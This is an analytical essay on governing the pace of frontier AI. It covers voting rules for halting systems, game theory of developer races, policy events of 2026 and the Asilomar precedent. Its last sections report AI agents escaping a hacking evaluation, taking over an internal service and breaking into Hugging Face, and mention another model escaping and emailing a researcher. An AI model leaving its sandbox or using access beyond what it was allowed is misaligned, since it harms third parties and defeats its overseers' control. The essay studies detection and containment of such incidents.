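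How a rule counts silence also matters, because an emergency may be over before everybody has answered. Suppose each keyholder has a one-in-four chance of being out of reach. If silence counts as a refusal to halt, three-of-five approval stops only 68% of real dangers. If silence counts as a vote to halt, it stops 97%, but it also stops harmless work about 20% of the time. A group that can meet for a month before deciding on a pause can largely ignore this problem, but keyholders who have to contain an incident within hours need to agree in advance how to count silence.

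The last two columns of the table show how many keyholders an attacker must control to abuse each rule. Forcing a halt, perhaps to cripple a rival or switch off the AI that a government's opponents depend on, takes *k* keyholders. Keeping a dangerous system running takes *n*−*k*+1, enough to leave fewer than *k* honest ones. The two numbers always add up to *n*+1, so each extra approval required makes a malicious halt harder but a justified one easier to block. With five keyholders, three-of-five is the only rule that is equally hard to abuse in both ways.

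More keyholders can improve both figures. If five of nine must agree, an attacker has to capture five to force a halt or block one, and keyholders as good as those in the example would stop 98% of real dangers and halt harmless work less than 0.1% of the time. But the four extra keyholders help only if they are as competent and independent as the others. If one president can dismiss all nine, an attacker needs to capture only the president. A decision to halt must also take effect, and without enforcement, a keyholder who loses the vote can carry on anyway. Some engineers want to build such a rule into AI hardware, so that chips would need several signatures to keep working.

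### The price of getting agreement

The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock asked how many members' agreement a rational person would require before their group could act (*A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, a chapter of *The Calculus of Consent*, 1962). They concluded that the best rule, for that person and that type of decision, is the one with the lowest sum of external costs and decision costs. External costs are the harm a person can expect from decisions that others take against their interests. These fall as more people have to agree, and reach zero when everyone must, because the person can then refuse. Decision costs are the time and effort of reaching agreement. They rise with the number of people required, steeply so near unanimity.

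Reaching a decision becomes much harder as a voting rule approaches unanimity, because nobody can replace a voter who refuses. If a proposal needs six votes out of ten, its supporters can ignore a member who asks too much and seek another vote. If it needs all ten, each member can try to claim the whole benefit of the agreement in return for a vote. Buchanan and Tullock expect agreement to be almost impossible in large groups under such a rule. The last developer to join a worldwide pause would be in this position. It could ask for chips, money or an exemption for its own best model, and it would do best by appearing unreasonable.

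The opposite extreme is a rule that lets any single person commit the whole group. Buchanan and Tullock imagine a town where any resident can order street repairs at public expense. Each resident gets the full benefit of a better street but pays only a small share of the bill, so the town spends far too much on roads. A single commissioner with sole control of repairs would cost the average taxpayer less. The comparison favours a central authority over many developers who can each impose a risk on everybody. It is less reassuring about capture, because a road commissioner can waste money but does not have enough power to take over the town.

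In another chapter, *The Costs of Decision-Making*, they add that dictatorship is the most efficient rule if only decision costs matter. They call this the "element of truth" in the belief that dictatorships are efficient. But they argue that nobody should consider decision costs alone. A person who fears what the dictator might decide will accept slower decisions in order to have a say.

Buchanan and Tullock say that unanimity gives complete protection only if it covers private decisions as well as public ones. This condition is easy to miss when applying their theory to AI, because the theory can seem to recommend unanimity to anyone who fears harm from others. If governments can halt AI only by unanimous agreement, while companies can build it without asking anyone, the rule protects companies from a bad order but leaves everyone else exposed to harm from what the companies build. *The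 Rule of Unanimity*, the chapter on this subject, treats a failure to act together as a failure to remove an external cost. So if the dangerous work continues while governments bargain over a halt, the delay prolongs people's exposure to harm as well as taking up the negotiators' time.

They also argue that a group shouldn't use one rule for everything. People will insist on near-unanimity for decisions that could take away their basic rights or property, and accept less for ordinary public services. By that reasoning, a few keyholders might be enough to suspend one model for a week, but many more would have to agree to confiscate a company's weights or to let one party alone keep using a model.

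### Veto players and the status quo

Tsebelis (1995), in *Decision Making in Political Systems*, compares countries by their number of veto players, which can be institutions, such as a president or the chambers of a legislature, or the parties in a coalition. A British-style government with a single party in charge has one veto player, while coalition, presidential and federal systems have several.

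In this theory, change becomes harder as the number of veto players grows, as their positions move further apart, and as the members of each one become more united. Two governments with opposed aims can therefore be a greater obstacle than five companies that mostly agree. The theory can be used to compare arrangements with quite different formal structures. Tsebelis's later book *Veto Players* applies it to countries as different as the United States, with two weak parties and two chambers, and Denmark, with many strong parties and one chamber.

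Veto players protect whatever rules are in place, so they would protect a pause once it had begun. If five governments must all agree before the rules change, a pause is hard to adopt and equally hard to lift, even if later research shows that the danger was small. Governments might be less willing to stop if they feared being unable to restart. With an expiry date, the pause ends by default, which makes it easier to agree to at the start but also lets any one government end it by refusing to renew it.

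The usual conclusion is that countries with many veto players keep their promises better but adapt more slowly to shocks. *Veto Players and Policy Trade Offs*, an Inter-American Development Bank paper, questions whether this trade-off is inevitable and looks at how political institutions work over time. Veto players who expect to deal with each other for years may have reason to cooperate in a crisis. They may also agree beforehand to let one of them act first.

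### What divided governments did in early 2020

COVID-19 tested these ideas. Governments had to decide within days, knowing little about the virus, whether to close schools and shut down much of daily life. If veto players slow change, federal states and coalition governments should have acted later than others.

Toshkov, Carroll and Yesilkagit (2021), in *Government capacity, societal trust or party preferences*, studied how quickly up to 31 European countries responded to COVID-19, using data up to 1 April 2020. They counted each country's confirmed cases when its government announced nationwide school closures or a national lockdown, and treated a higher count as a slower response. Federal states, and states that give their regions more authority, tended to act at higher case counts. The result was less precise for formal federalism than for regional authority, as expected with only four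 federal countries (Austria, Belgium, Germany and Switzerland) in the sample.

Other veto points seemed to make no difference, as countries with two legislative chambers, minority governments or more parties in the coalition were not significantly slower. Toshkov and colleagues suggest that governments had quickly concentrated decisions in a small group of ministers, sidelining parliament and long cabinet negotiations. If so, the veto players had formal powers but did not hold up decisions in the emergency.

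Bel, Gasulla and Mazaira‐Font (2021), in *The Effect of Health and Economic Costs on Governments’ Policy Responses*, found the opposite for federalism. They studied 36 members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and measured confirmed cases per million people when each government first had at least two severe restrictions in place. Their model controlled for health spending, trade, tourism and the number of countries already under restrictions when the first case appeared. Unitary states, in which the central government holds the main authority, acted later than federal ones, at about 2.7 times as many cases per million (coefficient 1.01, standard error 0.31). The result held in a larger sample of 45 countries. Coalition governments again showed no significant delay, and neither did parliamentary systems compared with presidential ones.

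Differences in method may explain part of the conflict. Toshkov and colleagues tested each political factor separately, controlling only for population, so other traits of federal countries could account for the delay. In their data, countries with effective governments and trusting societies also acted late. Countries that scored one standard deviation higher on government effectiveness had almost three times as many cases when they closed schools. Bel and colleagues controlled for more, but only about eight of their 36 countries were federal, and they warn against strong causal claims. They also counted some regional policies, whereas Toshkov and colleagues counted only national ones. A federation whose regions can close schools without asking the capital may therefore look quick if regional closures count, but slow if only national policies do, because a national lockdown requires negotiation.

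In a pandemic, federalism may let regions block a national halt, but it may also let them impose one at home. *Thinking politically about intersectoral action*, a review of pandemic responses around the world, reports that the autonomy of Australia's states, which a National Cabinet coordinated, was associated with fewer cases and deaths. In Nigeria, conflicting federal and state rules caused political friction. *Application of the Policy Regime Framework to understand COVID-19 policy response* summarises research finding that China's strict, centralised hierarchy weakened its early warning and preparedness, and that the American response was incoherent.

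Wider comparisons suggest that formal institutions had little effect on Covid-19 responses in the first months. Jensen, Lynggaard and Kluth's *Comparing 31 European Countries Responses to the Covid-19 Crisis* cites a study of more than 43 countries and territories in which the difference between unitary and federal states mattered little. It also cites a study that found checks and balances had a limited effect on how strict European governments were, because the public and the parties rallied behind those in office. *Qualitative comparative analysis of policies implemented by 26 European countries* lists Belgium, Cyprus, the Czech Republic and Spain among the countries that locked down in time despite fragmented party systems and weak governing parties. Judges later found Spain's measures unconstitutional.

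In *The Politics of Covid-19 Containment Policies in Europe*, Plümper and Neumayer tracked the daily strictness of restrictions in 26 European democracies. Political factors explained almost none of the variation in the first wave. From autumn 2020 to spring 2021, however, governments with more division among their parties imposed looser restrictions, while those facing a more divided opposition imposed stricter ones. Plümper and Neumayer attribute the change to politicians having learned that there was more than one defensible way to manage the virus, and to voters having grown tired of restrictions.

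For AI, this suggests that veto players may give way during a sudden, visible emergency but reassert themselves during a long pause. A pause would have to survive months of argument about whether the danger was real and who was losing most from the pause. It might also begin without evidence as visible as full hospitals to convince doubters. The countries in these studies already had governments with the legal power to impose restrictions once veto players stepped aside, whereas no government has that power over all the world's AI developers.

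Countries are the closer comparison, and their record of coordination is poor. Toshkov and colleagues find it remarkable that European states, after watching the Covid-19 crisis in Italy, neither acted at the same time nor coordinated their measures, even though the European Union gave them ways to do so. The states did learn from each other, though. In the base model of Bel and colleagues, each additional country already under restrictions when the virus arrived was associated with roughly half as many cases per million before a government acted. But a country that locked down protected its own people even if its neighbours did not follow, whereas a developer that stops alone remains exposed to whatever the others build.

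## How competition between developers affects a pause

A developer that slows down alone loses customers and researchers to its rivals. In July 2026, 1,171 people at the leading companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, which says that every company and every country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down by itself. The statement asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI research. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it, according to *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* by the blogger Mowshowitz.

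Game theory offers two explanations for why companies keep racing even though they want a slower race. The remedy depends on which explanation is right.

### Two reasons to keep racing

Suppose two developers, A and B, must each choose to slow down or race. The numbers below show how much each developer values an outcome, from 0 (worst) to 4 (best), with A's value first. In a prisoner's dilemma, each developer most wants to race while the other slows down.

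| Prisoner's dilemma | B slows down | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows down** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

Developer A does better by racing, whatever developer B does. A gets 4 instead of 3 if B slows down, and 2 instead of 0 if B races. B reasons the same way, so both race and get 2, although each would get 3 if both slowed down.

In an assurance game, each developer most wants both to slow down. Its second choice is to race while the other slows, which would be its first choice in a prisoner's dilemma. It may prefer that both slow down because it believes that racing could kill everyone, including its own staff.

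| Assurance game | B slows down | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows down** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

A no longer gains by racing when B slows down. But it still prefers to race if B does, so mistrust alone can keep both racing. With these numbers, A should slow down only if it thinks B is more than two-thirds likely to slow down too.

Confidence that every rival will slow down is harder to reach with more developers. Suppose a single developer that races is enough to spoil the slowdown for everyone else, and each developer thinks that each of its rivals is 90% likely to slow down, independently of the others. With two developers, 90% is more than enough confidence for both to slow down. With five, the chance that all four rivals slow down is 0.9⁴, or about 66%, which is just below the confidence each developer needs. All five would then race, even though they all preferred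 a joint slowdown and thought each rival very likely to take part.

Verification can solve an assurance game by itself, because a developer that can see its rivals slowing down has no reason to race. In a prisoner's dilemma, cheating must also carry a penalty, because a developer that knows its rival has slowed down still gains a point by racing. A penalty of more than one point is enough to turn the dilemma into an assurance game if inspectors catch every cheat, but it must be more than two points if they catch only half.

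Rivals can also punish each other by going back to racing. Suppose two developers play the prisoner's dilemma every month, with a 10% chance each month that the contest ends for good. Each earns 3 points a month while both cooperate. A developer that cheats earns 4 a month until the other notices, then 2 a month once both are racing. Cheating has a lower expected total than cooperating if the other side notices within six months, but a higher one if it takes seven. The threat to resume racing therefore deters cheating only if inspectors work quickly enough, and it is worthless if one successful cheat can win the whole contest.

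### What more rivals do to safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models a race between several teams to build the first transformative AI, which ends when one team succeeds. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, so more caution slows a team down, and the team with the highest score wins. The probability that the winner's AI is safe equals the winner's safety level.

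A disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If the AI is safe, the winner gets 1 and each loser gets 1−*e*, where *e* is enmity, meaning how much a team minds a rival's success. A team is as happy with a rival's safe AI as with its own when *e* is 0, and considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster when *e* is 1.

If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, each of *n* teams chooses a safety level of *μ*/(*ne*), or full safety if that figure is above 1. If *μ* and *e* are both 1, two teams choose a safety level of one-half, and the chance of disaster is 50%. Five teams choose one-fifth, which raises the chance to 80%. Each of the five is less likely to win, so it expects to lose less by taking a risk that matters only if it wins. Halving the enmity, *e*, lowers the five-team risk to 60% and makes two teams completely safe. A larger *μ* also reduces the risk, because the outcome of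 the race then depends more on skill than it did before and less on skimping on safety.

The race is more dangerous when every team knows the others' capabilities. The leader then chooses a safety level equal to its lead over the second team divided by *e*, again up to a maximum of 1, because any more caution would give the second team a reason to overtake it by taking risks. In the same example, the average chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67% with two teams and from 80% to 83% with five.

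However, adding a third team can slightly reduce the risk if teams know only their own capabilities and have little enmity. The best of three teams is likely to be more capable than the best of two, so it can be more cautious without falling behind. When *μ* is 1 and *e* is 0.1, adding a third team reduces the risk from 39.4% to 37.5%.

These percentages depend on the numbers put into the model and are not forecasts. The model also assumes that second place brings no commercial reward and that the teams choose once and cannot make agreements. Real developers sell similar products for years and can negotiate. But they do know roughly how they compare with one another, because public benchmarks rank their AI systems within weeks of release.

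Safety inspectors could publish whether a company is keeping its promises without revealing how capable its unreleased models are. The finding about information is therefore not an argument against inspections, because the harm in the model comes from knowing who is ahead.

### The September proposal

The main real-world test began on 12 September 2026, when Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on the whole industry to slow down. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that he had changed his mind partly because AI had been advancing much faster since the summer, as it did more of the work of building its successors. The July break-in at Hugging Face had also alarmed him, and he thought that a more capable group of agents with similar faults could do catastrophic damage.

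Amodei had seen little point in a pause in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling dangerous ones. Current models can deceive and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers can study those faults directly. He believed that an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger, if developers used the time for safety research. He proposed that companies continue training but take long enough to make each model safe, with outsiders confirming that they had.

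His plan has three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier developer gives outside experts the kind of continuing access that its employees have. The experts check whether it keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trains its models as well as the finished products. Anthropic committed itself to this step immediately.
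2. **Coordination among democracies.** Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this is legally difficult and would need government support.
3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, on a ladder that runs from modest measures up to a full pause, as far as each side can verify that the other is complying.

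According to 龙's *Anthropic CEO谈放缓AI研发*, Amodei told CBS the next day that evaluators could report what pace they could keep up with, and that this might become one factor in a speed limit. He also said that companies should discuss how fast to release models only if government is present.

Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX and its AI business, wrote that "Dario is right" about an hour after the essay appeared. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed at 12:30 p.m. that day, and Demis Hassabis, the co-founder and chair of Google DeepMind, endorsed the direction at 7 p.m. but added that the details needed work. Altman also promised to give independent evaluators employee-like access at OpenAI, in a reply reproduced in *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026). Microsoft's Satya Nadella also supported the idea, but Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which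 sells the chips that developers compete to buy, had spoken against slowing down two days earlier, according to *‘All Together Now’ in AI* (Parekh, 2026).

This agreement among rivals was unusual, but it doesn't show whether they are in an assurance game or a prisoner's dilemma, because a company would endorse a joint slowdown in either. In an assurance game it would want the joint slowdown, while in a prisoner's dilemma it would gain if the others slowed down and it did not. Berkowitz noted that the companies had not yet agreed on what "slow" meant.

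### Who would write the rules

An agreement between competing AI developers to pause together could be illegal in the United States and may expose them to prosecution. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids agreements between companies that unreasonably restrain trade, and a joint decision to delay better products resembles what a cartel does. According to an article in Lawfare, the legal risk depends on how firmly the companies commit themselves. A company that pauses alone faces little legal risk because it has made no agreement, but competition discourages pausing alone.

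The article's main example is a scheme proposed by the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. Developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer pauses work on it, and the other developers are told and pause work on similar models. Researchers then investigate and reduce the danger, and everyone resumes once the models meet safety thresholds set in advance. If each company decides for itself whether to pause under public pressure, the scheme raises few antitrust problems. A binding promise to stop when a competitor's model fails raises more, but it would also give each company more reason to trust the others.

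Antitrust law helps keep control over AI dispersed by preventing leading companies from combining. An exemption for pacing would let those companies make some decisions together. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, objected that a few firms would write the rules for everyone, protected by an antitrust waiver. Cohere competes with those firms and so has an interest in the matter, but such rules could also most easily shut out smaller competitors. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption "a ruse" and propose a different way to organise safety talks until the US government provides real leadership.

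In *Frontier Overhangs*, Thompson (2026) allows that the call for pacing may be sincere but thinks pacing would also help the leading companies strategically by giving them time to deal with imbalances that rapid progress has created. The media scholar Dave Karpf makes a similar point about Anthropic in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026). He agrees with Amodei that commercial pressure makes AI more dangerous but notes that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. It was also preparing to sell shares to the public and had not delayed the sale despite its concern.

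Whether slowing AI development would entrench the leading companies depends more on the rules than on the companies' motives. A limit on the most capable models would mainly restrain the leaders, and smaller companies could use the time to catch up. Requiring expensive audits of every developer would have the opposite effect. If the leading companies draft the rules in private, they have a reason to prefer audits. Requiring government approval of any agreement, with smaller developers and outside critics taking part, would reduce the risk of self-serving rules, though it would also give the government more power over the industry.

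Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Karpf's strongest objection, in the newsletter post *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), is that bank supervisors are effective because the government can impose serious penalties, while evaluators admitted by the company itself have no such backing. This objection matters most if the companies are in a prisoner's dilemma, where seeing a rival cheat does not help unless somebody can punish it. In an assurance game, evaluators without legal powers could still be enough to keep the companies' trust in each other.

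### How much time the American lead can buy

Even a perfect agreement among American developers would leave out China. In a passage that Berkowitz quotes, Amodei accepts that democracies can slow down only by as much as the lead American companies have over their authoritarian rivals. If they slow down more, he writes, Chinese projects will pull ahead and create a serious risk to national security.

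Competition severely limits how much the leading developers can delay their progress by slowing down alone. However gently they slow down, they lose their lead once the delay equals it. Suppose American developers are three months ahead of Chinese developers and both have been advancing at the same speed. If the Americans halve their speed, the Chinese catch up after six months, when the Americans are three months behind where they would otherwise have been. If the Americans slow down by only a quarter, they keep the lead for a year, but the total delay is still three months.

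Amodei hoped to gain a year or two. Raschka's comparison with China's best open-weight model suggests a lead of about three months. Epoch AI, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026), found a larger gap in hacking ability, and unreleased models could make the true lead longer. But on these figures, the lead would provide much less time than Amodei hoped for, and the rest would have to come from slowing China as well.

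One way to lengthen the lead over Chinese developers is to restrict China's access to chips. In a paper about the AI competition in 2028, Anthropic argues for tighter controls on the compute that Chinese developers can obtain and for action against distillation, the practice of training a model on the outputs of a better one. If these measures worked, they would allow a longer slowdown. But they might also convince Chinese leaders that the slowdown was a plan to keep their country behind.

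Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, expects China to refuse any deal that would leave it permanently in second place. He thinks the United States should be ready to threaten to throttle Chinese AI to get a deal in which both sides slow down. The threat is useful only if China believes the restrictions will end when it cooperates. Otherwise, China would expect to slow down and still face the restrictions.

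*America First*, a newsletter essay, speculates that if Chinese developers depend heavily on American models, coordination among American companies might be enough to slow development in both countries, because slower public releases would also slow foreign imitators. If every month of American delay also delayed Chinese developers by half a month, American companies with a three-month lead could delay for six months before losing it. The essay acknowledges that the idea has little empirical support and suggests measuring how much of each foreign release derives from American models. It also considers slowing public releases more than work inside the companies. That would preserve the American lead but do less to reduce the risk from a dangerous model that had not been released.

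The need to protect the US lead is also disputed. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but thinks the danger of a Chinese lead has been asserted more than demonstrated. He asks how a small advantage in AI models would become military domination, and why energy, manufacturing and alliances would matter so little. If a brief Chinese lead would do only limited harm, the United States could accept slowing down by more than its present lead.

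A treaty would remove the limit if both countries obeyed it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) includes a draft text that would postpone AI far beyond human ability, possibly for decades, and proceed in stages. It acknowledges that the United States would give up its lead and that inspections could leak secrets. The think tank IFP recommends that the two governments start smaller, by using their existing talks on AI to write joint guidelines for rapid progress and prepare ways to verify compliance. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) surveys methods that one country could use alone and methods that need the other's cooperation. The methods a country could use alone are available before any treaty and could give each government some of the assurance it needs to sign one.

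### Washington's answer

The US government had rejected a pause before Amodei's essay appeared. According to the Center for American Progress, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 8 September, "We can't pause", because the Chinese would not. Late on 12 September David Sacks dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, people would know that the proposal was "just another bid for regulatory capture" or an election trick. Sacks also repeated the argument that slowing down would let China catch up, so he was daring the companies to do something he considered unwise.

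The challenge fairly tests only what a company can do alone. A company in an assurance game, where each would prefer to slow down if the others did, would be right to refuse the challenge until the others agreed to slow down. But Anthropic and OpenAI could each have announced limits on their own progress and seen whether the other followed, with little antitrust risk.

Altman and Amodei took their warnings to the United Nations Security Council on 23 September. *At the UN and in Washington, Leaders Clash on Approach to AI* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that the day before, UN Secretary-General António Guterres had complained of an extraordinary transfer of power from governments to a few companies and individuals. His complaint also applies to the pace of AI development if the companies alone decide it.

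On 29 September President Trump met the heads of the leading AI companies at the White House. He and six companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The White House was considering whether to make the accord binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. The administration had accepted much of Amodei's case for inspection but declined to slow AI development. It also set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which does not limit either country's progress.

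### What had changed by December

Anthropic and OpenAI did bring in embedded evaluators. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given employee-like access to six people from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. The company cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In mid-November, OpenAI described agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each group works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, although OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed.

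Outsiders can now check some claims they previously had to take on trust, and one organisation, METR, has people inside two competing developers. But a company that stopped cooperating would face no legal penalty, and the developers had not agreed on a common limit on the pace of development for evaluators to verify. An evaluator can report that a company has followed its own safety rules and still not know whether it has slowed down.

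No public evidence shows that any developer did. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, eight weeks after the essay. It reported that Fable 5.2 completed 41.3% of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index to a professional standard, about twice the share for its earlier Claude Opus 5.5. OpenAI also released new models. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), it estimated that its agents completed 46% of the research tasks they were given in October that would take a person two to four hours, without help, up from 23% in March.

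These figures don't rule out a slowdown. A company might have finished training a November release before September, and progress might have been even faster without the new precautions. Amodei had also warned that paced progress would "still seem fast". But no company had published a rate it intended to stay below, so outsiders couldn't tell a modest slowdown from no slowdown.

On 24 November, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that many employees at the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones and had found them hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some employees thought the problems could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. Staff were also discussing whether to keep future frontier models for internal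 use only.

OpenAI told Axios that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that it might slow down or hold models back, but that keeping a model inside the company does not make it safe. If a company uses an unreleased model to build the next one, delaying the release protects the public from misuse in the meantime but may not slow the growth of capabilities. The delay would also leave the company's managers with exclusive access to its best AI, which is one of the conditions for a seizure of power.

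The companies' plans to sell shares also suggest what each was willing to give up. Altman said in September that OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do. Anthropic, which had proposed pacing, filed to go public on 26 October. Delaying a share sale has a real cost but does not necessarily slow research. Anthropic's filing does not establish that its concern was insincere, but it does mean the company was about to gain public shareholders with an interest in rapid growth.

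By November, Amodei was asking for legislation. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier. Anthropic had begun to follow parts of this framework voluntarily and hoped to formalise them later. Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable, though the sequence of steps in his September essay had ended in a full pause. He also thought American states should remain free to adopt stricter rules than the federal ones, and that complying with the law should not protect companies from being sued for harm.

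Amodei still relies partly on what he calls a race to the top, in which a successful company adopts good safety practices and others copy them to attract staff and customers. He admits that this works best for the leading company, and that being in the lead also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks the safety benefits don't justify the acceleration. He considers Anthropic's own safety standards badly inadequate, so in his view a rival that copies them still isn't safe and has also been drawn into a faster race. Embedded evaluators did spread from Anthropic to OpenAI within about a month, which is some evidence for Amodei's mechanism, but only for a practice that demands far less of a company than slowing down.

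Twelve weeks is a short time to negotiate a slowdown, and the companies had no government willing to organise one and no clear legal permission to do so themselves. The episode therefore provides too little evidence to tell whether they are in an assurance game or a prisoner's dilemma. But public agreement among the heads of four leading developers was not enough by itself to produce a visible slowdown.

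### Why biologists were able to stop

The molecular biologists who suspended some recombinant DNA experiments in 1974 were also dispersed, and nobody had the authority to make them all stop. Paul Berg of Stanford University had planned to put DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that can cause tumours in rodents, into a kind of bacteria that lives in the human gut. He put the experiment off after other scientists objected. In July 1974 he and ten colleagues published a letter asking laboratories around the world to postpone two types of work. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and the other would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that could copy itself inside bacteria.

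At the Asilomar conference the following February, about 140 scientists agreed on safety precautions that were stricter for riskier experiments, and they still ruled out the most dangerous ones. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much of the American research, turned this approach into guidelines that the laboratories it funded had to follow.

The moratorium held partly because it was limited. It covered a few kinds of experiment, so most biologists could continue their work, and it lasted only about seven months, with a meeting already planned to decide what came next. Its proponents included leaders of the field, who were giving up their own experiments. Few laboratories had the necessary skills, and their members knew each other. Scientists earned credit by publishing, so a laboratory that cheated would have had to hide its results or reveal that it had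 broken the moratorium. It would also have risked its reputation and, probably, its public funding.

These conditions made the situation close to an assurance game. A scientist who waited lost some time, but expected the others to wait too and could return to the same experiment later. Frontier AI developers would have to postpone their main product for much longer, and they can use an advance without publishing it. A rival government may also consider their work essential to its security.

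Writing in *Nature* in 2008, Berg said he expected commercial interests to make such an agreement harder to reach. He recalled that most of the scientists involved in the 1970s worked in public institutions and could speak freely, but many of their successors worked for companies.

Early in 1977, about two years after the Asilomar conference, researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, were racing other groups to isolate the rat gene for insulin, a step towards making the human hormone in bacteria. They used a DNA carrier that the NIH had not yet certified, although its guidelines required certification. They later destroyed the material and repeated the work with an approved carrier.

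## How a dangerous system is detected and contained across many organisations

The San Francisco biologists could undo their mistake because the unapproved material was still in their own laboratory. An AI system that has escaped onto the internet may be using machines that belong to several organisations, and the people who notice it first may not know whose it is. Stopping it requires somebody to detect that something is wrong, find out which system is responsible and who controls it, decide to act, and carry out the decision. These stages (detection, attribution, decision and execution) have different requirements, so a single chain of command may help a lot at one and very little at another.

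### The response in July 2026

The break-in at Hugging Face tested all four stages. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, and had switched off some of their usual safeguards to see their full abilities. Most of the agents involved ran on a research model that the company never meant to release. The test had 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had ever solved, according to the company's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Agents that were stuck left their test environment to look for answers and guessed that Hugging Face might have them.

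OpenAI described its side of the response in a technical report on 26 August. Hugging Face had released its own timeline a month earlier, and noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026) summarises it.

| Date (2026) | At OpenAI | At Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team sees an agent exchanging unauthorised messages, and cases of forbidden internet access | |
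| 27 June | An alert leads responders to the hacking test, but on-call staff advise that it need not stop | |
| 5–7 July | Responders find that agents have taken over an internal service, rebuild it and let the tests resume | |
| 11–13 July | The tests continue | Agents break into production systems until the security team cuts off their network access |
| 16 July | | Announces the attack, source unknown, and says it has told the police |
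| 17 July | Contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether its own data is affected | |
| 19 July | Receives an alert at 12:03 UTC and begins stopping the tests at 17:37 | |
| 20 July | Realises that its agents carried out the attack | Confirms that the evidence matches |
| 21 July | Announces that its models were responsible | |
| 23–29 July | Shuts down the remaining copies of the research model and its relatives | |

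OpenAI discovered its own role almost by accident. On 20 July its investigators found Hugging Face passwords and access keys among files the agents had left behind, and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already cancelled two of them because its attacker had stolen the same ones, and it had also found the name of an OpenAI server in its records of the attack. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), based on a talk OpenAI gave in August, dates the companies' first contact to 16 July, a day earlier than the technical report does. On either date, the companies had been in touch for at least three days before anyone realised they were investigating the same event.

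### Noticing the attack and finding its source

Hugging Face noticed the attack without OpenAI's help and didn't need anyone's permission to cut the agents off. Adding independent observers makes it more likely that at least one will act, which is also why adding independent developers is dangerous. If five organisations each have an independent 50% chance of noticing an intrusion, the chance that at least one notices is 97%. A victim also has a stronger motive to look for an intrusion than a developer whose test seems to be going well.

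Hugging Face could have noticed the attack sooner. According to noze, several of the company's security systems produced warnings at the time, but nobody gave them high enough priority or connected them. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) adds that the intruder moved through its systems over a weekend, and that serious alerts now reach a responder within minutes, any day of the week.

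OpenAI had the same problem on a larger scale. Either the team that saw the unauthorised messages in May did not tell the people who handled the compromised service in July, or those people did not grasp the importance of what they were told. In *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026), an OpenAI employee says that the company carefully watches agents doing internal coding work, but that models under evaluation run on a separate system, which it did not monitor by default. OpenAI says that its current monitoring, which examines a model's written reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in, though it made that estimate afterwards, when it knew what to look for.

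Some developers have learned of escapes by luck. According to Booth, Anthropic disclosed in April that it had learned of one when the model emailed a researcher who was eating lunch in a park. More observers would make detection less dependent on luck, but only if somebody collects and compares what they see. At both Hugging Face and OpenAI, warnings existed within the organisation but never reached anyone who could interpret them.

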